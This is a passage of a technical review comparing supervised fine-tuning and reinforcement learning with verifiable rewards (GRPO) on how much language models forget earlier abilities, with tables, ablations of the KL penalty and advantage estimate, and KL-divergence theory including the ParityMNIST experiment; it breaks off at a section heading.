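Training on one kind of reasoning might improve other abilities as well as preserve them. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested this with Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model without instruction tuning. They trained it with each method on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, the larger Qwen3-32B wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept those with correct final answers. They trained one SFT model on solutions with long explicit reasoning and another on solutions without it. For RLVR, they ran GRPO for 140 steps, with 16 answers per problem and no KL penalty.

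They then tested all the models on four mathematics benchmarks, four other reasoning benchmarks (science, programming, planning and medicine) and four that need little reasoning. The last four test whether a model can answer conversational questions about a passage (CoQA), use common sense about time (MC-TACO), follow instructions (IFEval) and spot invented facts (HaluEval). The table shows the average accuracy in each group.

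| Group of tests | Base model | SFT, long reasoning | SFT, no long reasoning | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

These averages are calculated from the individual scores. The paper reports an average of 60.0 for GRPO on other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0.

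SFT on mathematics and GRPO both raised the average on other reasoning, but much of that rise comes from the planning test, on which the base model scored 10.7% and every trained model at least 65%. On programming, the base model scored 29.7%, the first SFT model 21.9% and the GRPO model 40.6%. The clearest contrast is in the last row of the table, where SFT with long reasoning cut the average by more than half and GRPO raised it.

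Some of the scores behind that row are too low to measure knowledge. The first SFT model scored 2.3% on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can tell factual text from invented text. Random guessing should score about 50%, so the model was probably giving answers that the scoring program couldn't read. The base model's scores of 35.7% on HaluEval and 10.0% on CoQA suggest that it had this problem too, and GRPO may have improved those scores partly by teaching it to finish with a clear answer.

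The fall on IFEval, from 69.2% to 42.3%, is easier to count as a real loss. Huan and colleagues found that the SFT model applied patterns from mathematics to unrelated requests. When asked to write a resignation email with a title in a particular kind of bracket, it was far more likely than the base model to produce words such as "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively". Such deliberation can break length or format requirements.

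Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 publicly available reasoning models using a "transferability index". For each group of tests, they divide the average relative change in score, (new − base)/base, by the average relative change in mathematics. An index above zero means that the other abilities improved along with mathematics. On the tests that need little reasoning, all nine SFT models they list had a negative index, ranging from −3 to −166, while five of the six reinforcement learning models had a positive one. The exception, DAPO-Qwen-32B, had an index of −6.8, slightly worse than two of the SFT models. It was also the only reinforcement learning model listed with 32 billion parameters.

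The sign of the index is more reliable than its size. The SFT model trained without long reasoning kept more of its accuracy on these tests than the one trained with it, but had a worse index (−250 compared with −41) because its small gain in mathematics made the denominator small. The public models also differ in their starting points and training data. A fairer comparison within the audit uses General-Reasoner, a 14-billion-parameter model that its developers trained by reinforcement learning. Huan and colleagues built an SFT counterpart from the same base model and a distilled version of the same dataset of 232,000 problems. General-Reasoner had an index of +39, and the SFT counterpart had an index of −57.

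Results from other groups in 2026 are less direct. *GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training method that combines expert examples with the model's own answers, and compares it with ordinary SFT and GRPO. SFT used 100,000 mathematics examples, and GRPO used 10,000 problems with eight answers each. GRPO raised the average score on six mathematics tests more than SFT did with Qwen2.5-Math-7B (10.5 points against 5.2), but less with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model (1.2 against 3.4). With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, SFT lowered five of the six scores and GRPO lowered two, so SFT can make a model worse even at the subject it is trained on. These results cover only mathematics, so they do not show how well either method preserves a model's other abilities.

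Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai (2026) studied retention in a setting closer to practical use. In *Typhoon-S*, they adapted small models to Thai at the technology company SCB 10X. Their version of GRPO adds an ordinary next-word prediction loss so that the model can learn new facts during reinforcement learning. They report better Thai legal reasoning and knowledge of Thailand, with general abilities preserved, after about a day of training on four GPUs. Because the recipe mixes the two kinds of learning, it doesn't test one against the other, but it does suggest that RLVR can include some imitation without losing its main advantage.

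### New rules for a familiar task

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), whose title became the best-known slogan in this debate, addresses a slightly different issue from whether a model keeps its general abilities. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on a task under one set of rules and tested it on the same task under another. They used two tasks, each in a text version and an image version.

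In the first task, the model combines the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king each counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, as stated in the prompt. In the second task, the model navigates city streets. It was trained to give directions by compass point and tested on giving them with "left" and "right".

| Task, under the new rule | Before further training | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
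| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The navigation scores are the percentage of individual steps the model got right. In the text version, the model got four out of five steps right with "left" and "right" before SFT on compass directions, and almost none afterwards. It lost an existing ability as well as failing to generalise, which is why the experiment belongs alongside the retention studies. The experiment does not measure unrelated abilities such as programming.

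Chu and colleagues used PPO, GRPO's predecessor, and started reinforcement learning only after an initial round of SFT. They found that without this round, the model's output format was too unstable for reinforcement learning to work. They therefore compared continuing SFT with switching to reinforcement learning, and their result does not support dropping SFT altogether.

Later work challenges the claim that SFT generalises badly by changing how SFT is done. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* reports that when models learn from long worked solutions, their performance in other subjects first falls and then recovers as training continues. A researcher who stops training at the low point will conclude that SFT generalises badly. The recovery also depends on the quality of the data and the ability of the base model, so longer training does not guarantee it.

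Other replies focus on the training examples. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* reports that a carefully mixed dataset works much better than one written entirely by a larger model, and that SFT generalises much better when it trains on as many correct answers as reinforcement learning does. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the training data to narrow the gap between the two methods in models that process images.

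Differences in the number of answers seriously complicate the comparisons that use the same prompts for both methods. In the mathematics experiment of Huan and colleagues, the GRPO model generated 16 answers to each of 512 problems in each of 140 steps, about 1.15 million answers in all. The SFT model went through its 47,000 solutions one and a half times, so it trained on about 70,000 solutions, counting repeats. The GRPO model therefore learned from far more text and a much greater variety of solutions.

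### Small models, short runs and few families

The four main retention studies differ in settings that could affect how much a model forgets.

| Study | Models | Main source of SFT answers | SFT learning rate | RLVR learning rate | KL penalty (β) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 3B | DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o | 1 to 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 to 5 × 10⁻⁵ | None |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama 3, 1B and 8B; Qwen2.5, 1.5B and 7B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 10⁻⁴ (smaller models), 5 × 10⁻⁶ (larger) | Same | 0.05 |
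| Lai and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | Reference answers in the datasets | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 |
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3, 14B | Qwen3-32B | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | None |

In the last two studies, SFT's learning rate was 10 and 50 times higher than RLVR's, respectively. Gaps this wide make it hard to attribute all the loss of general abilities to SFT itself, though even equal rates would not make the two methods change the model equally, because their gradients differ in size. This objection applies less to the first two studies, where the learning rates for the two methods overlap or match.

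All the controlled runs used models of at most 14 billion parameters. The audit of public models includes models of up to 32 billion, but these also differ in training data and starting model, so its results can't be attributed to the training method alone. None of these experiments tested the much larger models that leading companies deploy.

The runs were also short. Chen and colleagues went through their data twice, or roughly 190 to 310 batches, and Huan and colleagues stopped GRPO after 140 steps. Shenfeld and colleagues gave RLVR a single pass through the prompts. A model that loses little general ability in a few hundred steps might still lose much more over many thousands. The dip and recovery seen in SFT is a reason not to extrapolate from short runs in either direction.

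All four studies use Qwen models, and three use only Qwen in their main controlled comparison. The fourth also includes Llama, which lost about twice as much as Qwen under SFT, and this is some reason for caution about the size of the effect. RLVR did better than SFT in both families, but a figure such as 38.5 points comes from one Llama model trained on one task with one recipe.

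## Which ingredient of reinforcement learning protects old abilities?

GRPO differs from SFT in several ways, so comparing the two doesn't show which difference protects a model's other abilities. Several research groups have tried to find out by removing or replacing one ingredient at a time. Their experiments mostly suggest that the protection comes from the source of the answers, and that a model forgets less when it trains on text close to what it would have written itself. The groups disagree about why that helps, and some of the results conflict.

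### The KL penalty

Shenfeld and colleagues' RLVR models kept their general abilities even though all were trained without a KL penalty, which is meant to keep a model close to its starting point. Chen and colleagues ran GRPO with the penalty (β = 0.05) and without it (β = 0). Gains and drops were similar in both settings across models and tasks, except when Llama models were trained on IFEval. GRPO with the penalty also had its largest drop there, so the penalty may matter most when RLVR does some damage.

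When Lai and colleagues removed the penalty from their seven-task sequence, the final average across the tasks was 59.5% instead of 60.0%, and accuracy on the science questions, the first task, stayed at 93.0%. However, training became unstable on the last three tasks, and they had to restart it several times from earlier checkpoints before it converged, so the 59.5% includes only the attempts that worked.

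Lai and colleagues' general tests give more reason for caution about removing the penalty. On POPE, the test for invented objects, the model trained without it scored 74.2% when asked to reason first, compared with 88.5% for ordinary GRPO and 86.6% for the base model. With direct prompts it scored 87.6%, above the base model's 82.2%, so it seems to invent objects mainly while writing out its reasoning. Lai and colleagues conclude that the penalty stabilises training but isn't the main reason RLVR retains earlier tasks. Their task scores support that, but the penalty may matter more for general abilities than for the trained tasks, since the 12-point fall from the base model on POPE is as large as the one SFT caused on MMMU.

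Lin and Han (2026), in *Surgical Post-Training*, argue that other researchers have dismissed the KL term too quickly. They collected wrong answers by Qwen3-8B to mathematics problems and had Gemini 2.5 Pro correct them with as few edits as possible, which gave about 4,000 corrected answers close to the model's own writing. Ordinary SFT on these answers still steadily lowered the model's IFEval score. The researchers then changed only the loss. They defined an implicit reward,

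r = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where π_ref is the frozen starting model, and minimised −log σ(r), where σ is the logistic function. With this loss, the IFEval score held steady.

The new loss multiplies each answer's SFT gradient by β(1 − σ(r)), where r rises as the answer becomes more likely than it was under the starting model. With β = 0.1, this weight starts at 0.05 and is almost zero by r = 10. A 1,000-token answer reaches r = 10 when each token has become about 10% more likely on average. As Lin and Han observe, the method therefore works much like stopping training early on each example. The result may depend as much on the amount of training as on the reference model.

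Their finding is compatible with the GRPO experiments. A term tied to the starting model can help when the training answers are fixed in advance, even if GRPO, where the model keeps writing new answers, mostly doesn't need one.

### The advantage estimate and negative examples

Chen and colleagues tested whether GRPO's group-relative advantage protects old abilities by replacing GRPO with REINFORCE, which does not use that advantage estimate. The table gives gains and drops in percentage points for the two larger models.

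| Model and trained task | REINFORCE gain | REINFORCE drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 17.8 | 7.7 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 8.6 | −0.1 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 7.5 | −0.8 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 5.7 | 2.9 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 6.4 | −0.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 11.9 | −0.1 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

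REINFORCE learned less in every row, so its small drops could mean that the model changed less. The Countdown result for Qwen is evidence against this. REINFORCE gained 11.9 points there with no loss elsewhere, while SFT gained 10.4 and lost 29.2. Llama's MMLU result is similar. The drop was −0.1 for REINFORCE, which gained 8.6 points, and 38.5 for SFT, which gained 11.1.

The results on IFEval are less clear. For each point Qwen gained on IFEval, it lost about half a point on other tasks when trained with REINFORCE, and about a quarter of a point when trained with SFT. Chen and colleagues conclude that the advantage estimate mainly affects how much the model learns. That holds for MMLU and Countdown, but on IFEval the estimate seems to have reduced forgetting too.

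Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether GRPO's negative weights on wrong answers matter by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on chemistry questions with four methods.

| Source of answers | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model as it trains (on-policy) | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Other models (off-policy) | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce is the basic form of REINFORCE, with no baseline. SimPO trains on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the correct one relative to the wrong one. The correct answers came from the SFT data and the wrong ones from an outside model.

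1–0 Reinforce had nearly the same trade-off between new and old abilities as GRPO, while SimPO's trade-off resembled that of SFT. Changing the source of the answers had a large effect on the trade-off, whereas adding wrong answers had little. The algebra of baselines predicts this small effect for the on-policy methods.

The off-policy half of the comparison is weaker because SimPO's loss differs from SFT's in more than its use of wrong answers, and an outside model's mistakes may not be ones that Qwen would make. Shenfeld and colleagues chose SimPO because subtracting the likelihood of wrong answers made training unstable. They ran the four-way comparison on one task with one small model, but Lin and Han's result is consistent with theirs. Lin and Han's modified SFT loss never used wrong answers, yet it preserved IFEval scores as well as Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on pairs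 of correct and wrong answers.

### Written reasoning

RLVR usually has the model write out its reasoning before answering, while SFT datasets often contain only short answers. Lai and colleagues tested whether the reasoning itself protects old abilities by running GRPO with prompts that asked for the answer alone. The average across the seven tasks was 59.4%, nearly the same as with reasoning, and final accuracy on the science questions was slightly higher, at 94.7%. MMLU-Pro scores were higher than the base model's with both kinds of prompt. Reasoning helped with geometry, but RLVR retained old abilities without it.

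Zhang and colleagues found that the reasoning in SFT data does matter. They trained models on jigsaw puzzles and, separately, on competition mathematics. For each task they ran SFT on three versions of the data: answers alone, answers with reasoning by GPT-4o, and correct answers with reasoning by a model they had already trained with GRPO. The table shows results in percent for 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. RefCOCO tests locating an object from a description, DocVQA tests reading scanned documents, and GSM8K tests grade-school mathematics.

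| Test | Base model | GRPO | SFT, answers only | SFT, GPT-4o reasoning | SFT, GRPO model's answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jigsaw puzzles (trained) | 0 | 75 | 80 | 78 | 81 |
| RefCOCO | 90.0 | 89.4 | 32.9 | 52.5 | 81.4 |
| DocVQA | 94.4 | 94.4 | 67.1 | 92.1 | 93.5 |
| POPE | 86.2 | 86.0 | 16.3 | 74.1 | 83.1 |
| MMMU | 51.3 | 50.0 | 22.4 | 46.1 | 48.8 |
| Competition mathematics (trained) | 32.1 | 49.3 | 30.3 | 45.0 | 53.4 |
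| GSM8K | 90.1 | 90.2 | 21.8 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
| MATH-500 | 66.6 | 64.8 | 26.4 | 57.2 | 66.4 |
| IFEval | 80.6 | 80.5 | 57.2 | 64.4 | 80.0 |

SFT on answers alone damaged old abilities the most. Some of the damage came from a change in output format. After learning to answer puzzles with a list of digits, the model often answered RefCOCO prompts with a list of numbers instead of the expected structured output. Adding GPT-4o's reasoning to the training data reduced the losses on every old test in the table.

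The benefit was less consistent in the 3-billion-parameter image model. Its POPE score fell from 86.9% to 85.9% after SFT on answers alone, but to 69.4% after SFT with GPT-4o's reasoning. GPT-4o could not solve the puzzles, so the researchers gave it each solution and asked for notes on how the pieces might fit. The image model was therefore learning to imitate commentary on answers GPT-4o had been given, which is a poor substitute for reasoning that leads to an answer.

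These results are consistent with the GRPO runs without reasoning. In RLVR, the model trains on short answers it has just written, while the short answers in an SFT dataset may be unlike anything it would write. Reasoning seems to help SFT by leading up to an unfamiliar answer more gradually, which is less necessary in RLVR.

### How on-policy must the answers be?

The training in the last column of the table is still SFT, with the same settings as the other two SFT runs. The new answers removed most of the forgetting in the image model and nearly all of it in the text model. So in at least some cases, preventing most of the forgetting doesn't require fully on-policy training, which generates new answers before every update.

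Chen and colleagues tested several intermediate degrees. Their Self-SFT method is rejection sampling fine-tuning in which the initial model writes all the answers, five per prompt. The table shows the resulting drops, in percentage points, for their two smaller models.

| Model and trained task | Self-SFT | SFT on a larger model's answers | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 6.9 | 26.2 | 1.6 |
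| Llama 1B, MMLU | 34.6 | 28.9 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 25.3 | 24.2 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 3.0 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 | 11.9 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 | 29.5 | 0.9 |

Self-SFT did less damage than ordinary SFT in three cases and more in the other three. It never came close to GRPO on MMLU or Countdown, so training on answers the model had written beforehand was not enough to protect its old abilities.

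Replacing the training answers with new ones from the current model helped a great deal. Iterative-SFT does this at the start of each epoch, or pass through the prompts. Chen and colleagues tested it on IFEval and MMLU with Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The models matched or exceeded ordinary SFT's accuracy on the trained task, with little or no forgetting. The method takes less compute than sampling before every update, and it needs neither a KL penalty nor negative examples.

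They also ran SFT on answers that a model wrote during a GRPO run. This produced slightly smaller gains and slightly more forgetting than GRPO. Shenfeld and colleagues found something similar with a small image classifier that learned to recognise clothing and then to tell odd digits from even ones. A copy trained by SFT on the RL-trained classifier's outputs kept as much of its clothing knowledge as the RL-trained classifier did.

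A finished RLVR model's answers make better training data than the initial model's own, which caused large losses when used for training (Self-SFT). This is puzzling because the initial model's answers should be the most familiar to it. One possible reason is the learning rate, which was ten times higher for Chen and colleagues' smaller models than in Zhang and colleagues' jigsaw runs, although lowering it also made the models learn less from Self-SFT.

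Zhang and colleagues also tried doubling their learning rate. Within 100 steps, the 3-billion-parameter model's RefCOCO score fell from 88.8% to 0.1% when trained on GPT-4o's reasoning, but only to 81.1% when trained on the GRPO model's answers. The larger model's scores after 100 steps were much closer, at 67.0% and 68.8% respectively. Training on familiar answers can therefore reduce the damage SFT does at a high learning rate, but doesn't reliably prevent it. Unfamiliar answers aren't always harmful either, since Joshi and colleagues tuned ordinary SFT to match GRPO's gain and retention in Chen and colleagues' worst case, Llama 8B on MMLU.

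The forgetting may come from a small share of the training tokens. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares SFT examples with answers that the model writes itself. In many places, the SFT examples have a different token from the one the model confidently predicts. These "confident conflicts" are rare in the model's own answers, where unlikely tokens usually appear only when the model is unsure. Leaving the conflicting tokens out of the SFT loss nearly eliminated forgetting on the paper's benchmarks. If this holds generally, on-policy sampling protects old abilities partly by avoiding such tokens, and an off-policy dataset without them could be almost as safe.

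*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) tests whether the source of the training answers affects forgetting, apart from how much training changes the model. In a small experiment, SFT and on-policy distillation, in which a teacher guides the model on answers the model itself generates, shifted the model's output distribution by almost the same amount. But the model retained 83% of its earlier performance after SFT and 95% after distillation. A reinforcement learning run with a similar shift caused almost no forgetting, although it raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics by only 2.4 points.

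### Selective updates or on-policy sampling?

Chen et al. and Shenfeld et al. attribute RLVR's retention of old abilities to on-policy sampling. Lai et al. agree that it helps, and say more specifically that this is because RLVR concentrates its updates on problems the model can sometimes solve. If every sampled answer to a problem fails, the model learns almost nothing from it under GRPO, whereas SFT trains the model to imitate a solution it could not have produced. Lai et al. argue that the damage from such examples accumulates over several tasks.

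An earlier version of their paper expressed a related idea as a theorem. It defined the forgetting risk of an update g as gᵀFg, where the matrix F measures how sensitive the model's answers on old tasks are to each weight. Under certain assumptions,

expected risk of an RLVR update ≈ variance of the reward × risk of the SFT update.

For pass-or-fail rewards, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer, so it never exceeds one quarter. In the theorem, the advantage is the reward minus a baseline. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the reduction for individual answers. For example, if two of eight answers are correct, the squared advantage is 3 for each correct answer and 1/3 for each wrong one, so the average over all eight is exactly 1. The June 2026 version relies instead on measurements of how training treats problems of different difficulty,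 and describes a rigorous theory as an open problem.

The published rebuttals address other claims. Shenfeld and colleagues describe Lai and colleagues' explanation as learning from negative examples, and Chen and colleagues describe it as the effect of a particular advantage estimate. Their experiments count against those two ideas, but they don't rule out selective updates, because even basic REINFORCE is selective. Its expected update for a problem is

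∇p = p(1 − p) × (average gradient of correct answers − average gradient of wrong ones),

which shrinks towards zero for problems that the model almost never or almost always solves. On-policy sampling with a pass-or-fail reward therefore produces selective updates automatically. A comparison of on-policy and off-policy methods changes both at once and can't show which one matters.

Lai and colleagues' own method, RIF-RFT (rollout-based instance filtering), doesn't separate them either. It samples several answers to each problem before training and discards the problem if none earns a reward. It kept 37% to 81% of the problems, depending on the task, and cut total training time from 154 hours to 87. Average final accuracy fell from 60.0% to 57.5%, and the average decline from each task's best score grew from 2.3 to 4.5 points.

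In a control on the last two tasks, training on the filtered problems gave an average accuracy of 45.4%, compared with 42.6% for an equal number chosen at random. So solvable problems are more useful for training, at least in these single runs. But GRPO already learns little from the problems the filter removes, so the experiment can't show whether those problems make SFT forget. Running SFT on the filtered set would have been a more direct test.

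Self-SFT comes close to that test because it drops every problem that the initial model failed in all five attempts. It still caused large losses of old abilities, so removing those problems is not enough to prevent this. But Self-SFT doesn't fully reproduce GRPO's selectivity, because a problem that the model always solves contributes five examples to Self-SFT and almost nothing to GRPO.

Zhang and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which the wording was familiar to the model but the problems were hardly selected by difficulty. They stopped GRPO on the jigsaw puzzles after one epoch, when the model still solved fewer than 5% of them. They then paired that model's reasoning, most of which had led to wrong answers, with the correct solutions and used the result to train the base model by SFT. The 7-billion-parameter model learned to solve 79% of the puzzles and scored 86.0% on RefCOCO,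 compared with 52.5% after SFT on GPT-4o's reasoning. SFT on puzzles that the base model could not solve at all therefore did little damage when most of the text was in the model's own words.

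## Why would learning from the model's own answers preserve its other abilities?

The ablations suggest that old abilities survive mainly because the model learns from its own answers, but they don't explain why training on its own chemistry answers should preserve a model's coding ability better than training on someone else's. Researchers have proposed three explanations. One is that reinforcement learning finds a solution close to what the base model already did. Another is that reinforcement learning and SFT minimise the KL divergence in opposite directions. The third is that SFT teaches a style along with the answers, and that this style causes errors on other tasks.

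### The nearest correct policy

Suppose a base model answers "What is 2 + 2?" with "4" 60% of the time, "four" 10% of the time and a wrong number the other 30%. The checking program accepts both correct forms, so training can reach perfect accuracy in many ways. One is to drop the wrong answers and keep the correct ones in their original six-to-one ratio, with "4" at 86% and "four" at 14%. This gives KL(π‖π0) = ln(1/0.7) ≈ 0.36 nats (natural-log units), the lowest value for any perfectly accurate policy. A model that imitates a teacher that always writes "four" is just as accurate, but its KL(π‖π0) is ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30 nats.

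Shenfeld and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is biased towards the nearer solution. They support this with a theorem about pass-or-fail rewards, whose proof treats training as two repeated steps:

1. The model samples answers and the rule discards the wrong ones. The distribution of the remaining answers, q, is the perfectly accurate distribution with the lowest KL(q‖π).
2. The model adjusts its weights to fit q. A policy-gradient step does this because, with rewards of 0 and 1, its gradient equals the SFT gradient on q multiplied by the model's accuracy.

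The theorem assumes that the model fits q as closely as it can in every round, and that the policies it can represent form an exponential family. Under these assumptions, training converges to the perfectly accurate policy with the lowest KL(π‖π0) among those the model can represent.

Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't generally have this geometry. The assumption about fitting q is also unrealistic, even for a very simple model. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, write out the exact policy gradient for a softmax model, which turns a score for each answer into a probability. If each answer has its own adjustable score, as in the arithmetic example, one update changes the score of answer y in proportion to

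π(y) × (reward of y − average reward).

The average reward in the example is 0.7, so the score rises by 0.18 units for "4" but only 0.03 for "four", and falls by 0.21 for the wrong answer. The ratio of "4" to "four" therefore rises above six to one. Reinforcement learning then samples again from the changed model, which now writes "4" more often, so the ratio keeps growing. If the model instead kept fitting the first batch of correct answers, later steps would undo the increase.

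The table compares three policies that are right 99% of the time. At 100% accuracy, KL(π0‖π) would be infinite for all three, because the base model sometimes gives wrong answers and the policies never would. The second policy comes from following the softmax gradient in small steps.

| Policy | "4" | "four" | Wrong | KL(π‖π0) | KL(π0‖π) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest to the base model | 84.9% | 14.1% | 1% | 0.31 | 0.78 |
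| Softmax policy gradient | 96.1% | 2.9% | 1% | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| Imitation of a teacher who prefers "four" | 1% | 98% | 1% | 2.16 | 3.25 |

The policy gradient doesn't reach the nearest policy, but it gets much closer to that policy than imitation does. The theorem therefore seems to predict the direction of the bias correctly, even though its exact conclusion doesn't hold here.

*Denser ≠ Better* (2026) gives a formula that separates the cost of becoming more accurate from the cost of changing the wording. Write p0 for the base model's accuracy and p for the new model's. Then

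KL(π‖π0) = p ln(p/p0) + (1−p) ln[(1−p)/(1−p0)] + p KL(π⁺‖π0⁺) + (1−p) KL(π⁻‖π0⁻),

where π⁺ is the distribution of a model's correct answers and π⁻ that of its wrong ones. The first two terms depend only on accuracy and come to 0.31 in every row of the table. The rest is the cost of rewording, which is zero for the nearest policy, 0.07 for the policy gradient and 1.85 for the imitator.

The theorem concerns KL(π‖π0), but measurements of forgetting mostly use KL(π0‖π). *Denser ≠ Better* gives a corresponding result for KL(π0‖π). At any given accuracy below 100%, the policy that keeps the base model's relative probabilities among correct answers and among wrong answers minimises both divergences. The two can still rank other policies differently, so a proof about one doesn't necessarily apply to measurements of the other.

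### ParityMNIST and the oracle labels

Shenfeld and colleagues used their small image classifier, which they could train many times, to test whether closeness to the base model determines forgetting. In their ParityMNIST task, the classifier is given an image of a handwritten digit, and any digit of the same parity counts as a correct answer. For a picture of a 3, the correct answers are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9.

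They first trained the network on 500 of these digit images, each labelled with a randomly chosen correct answer, and 500 pictures of clothing from the FashionMNIST dataset. They then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. They collected about 500 results per method across different learning rates, schedules and checkpoints saved during training.

The SFT runs used three sets of labels, all of them correct:

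- One set labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1.
- Another chose between 0 and 4 for even digits and between 1 and 5 for odd ones.
- The "oracle" set drew labels from the perfectly accurate distribution closest to the base network's own.

If the base network had learned its random labels perfectly, it would give each correct digit a probability of 20%. KL(π‖π0) would then be ln 5 ≈ 1.61 for a network that copied the first set, ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92 for one that copied the second, and zero for one that copied the oracle.

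GRPO kept more of the clothing accuracy than SFT on either of the arbitrary sets. SFT on the oracle labels kept even more, and had the best trade-off of any method in the experiment. This is strong evidence that supervised training itself doesn't cause the extra forgetting, at least in this network. The results also fit the softmax calculation, in which policy gradient ends up near the closest solution without reaching it.

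Shenfeld and colleagues define the oracle as the distribution q that minimises KL(π0‖q) while giving wrong digits no probability. This definition has a small technical problem, because the base network gives every digit some probability, which makes the divergence infinite for every candidate. Taking the limit as accuracy approaches 100% solves this and gives the base network's own distribution with the wrong digits removed.

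A quadratic function of KL(π0‖π), measured on the digit images, accounted for 96% of the variation in the loss of clothing accuracy (R² = 0.96). The two arbitrary sets of labels led to different trade-offs between digit and clothing accuracy, but their results fell on the same curve of forgetting against KL. The opposite order, KL(π‖π0), predicted the loss almost as well (R² = 0.93), while measures of how far the weights had moved reached an R² of at most 0.58.

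It is not obvious why a change in the network's answers about digits should predict changes in its answers about clothing. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a bound on forgetting that uses a different measurement, the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one on text the old policy writes for the earlier task. This bound is easier to understand, because a model whose probabilities haven't changed on translation prompts translates as well as before. The paper concludes that a KL penalty on the new task's data can prevent forgetting only if those data are close enough to the old task's.

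Shenfeld and colleagues measure KL on the new task because a language model has too many earlier abilities to check them all. In ParityMNIST, they found that updates that changed the digit answers more also tended to point more in the direction that increased errors on clothing. But they say they can't explain the mechanism, and digits and clothing may be more tightly linked in a small network with only two tasks than chemistry and translation are in a language model.

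### How well KL predicts forgetting in language models

For the language models that Shenfeld and colleagues trained, a quadratic curve in KL(π0‖π) had an R² of 0.71. They attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of both the divergence and the accuracy. On the chemistry questions, GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce reached a given accuracy with a much smaller KL divergence than SFT or SimPO, as the closeness explanation predicts.

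Chen and colleagues found a looser relationship. They used 100 examples per task to estimate KL(π0‖π) for their two smaller models. The table gives the divergence for each run, with the average drop on other tasks in brackets.

| Model and trained task | Self-SFT | SFT on a larger model's answers | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 52.4 (6.9) | 61.1 (26.2) | 2.6 (1.6) |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 39.3 (34.6) | 48.4 (28.9) | 4.1 (0.3) |
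| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7 (25.3) | 1,254.7 (24.2) | 70.6 (−0.6) |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 25.0 (3.0) | 47.8 (6.2) | 1.5 (0.6) |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 (14.0) | 9.2 (11.9) | 0.4 (0.5) |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 (19.5) | 846.6 (29.5) | 34.9 (0.9) |

GRPO had the smallest divergence and the smallest drop in every row. But between the two kinds of SFT, the one with the larger divergence had the smaller drop in four of the six rows. Across all 18 runs, the correlation between divergence and drop was 0.52, so a linear fit would account for only about 27% of the variation in the drop.

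The link between divergence and lost ability looks even weaker across tasks. Llama had a divergence of 70.6 after GRPO on Countdown and lost nothing, while Qwen had a divergence of 3.0 after Self-SFT on MMLU and lost 14 points. Some of this may come from answer length, because the divergence of a whole answer adds up over its tokens. Answer length can't easily explain the four reversals, though, since each compares two runs with the same model and task.

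Self-SFT is a particular problem for the theory because it filters the base model's answers, which is also how the proof constructs the nearest correct policy. A model that fit this filtered distribution perfectly should be the language-model version of the oracle. In practice, Self-SFT on MMLU moved Llama almost ten times as far from the base model as GRPO did.

This is probably because five samples per prompt represent a distribution over whole paragraphs very poorly. ParityMNIST has only ten possible answers, so a modest number of labels can represent the oracle well. A language model that trains twice on the same few answers learns their exact wording and becomes less likely to produce the many other answers it might have given. Staying close to the base model's distribution on average is not enough if the training set is a small, fixed sample.

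*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* provides another counterexample, in which SFT and on-policy distillation shifted the model by almost the same amount but preserved different shares of its earlier performance. Divergence on the new task reliably separates GRPO from SFT in these experiments, but it doesn't reliably rank SFT recipes against each other. Divergence is probably a useful warning sign and only part of the cause.

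### Forward and reverse KL with two modes

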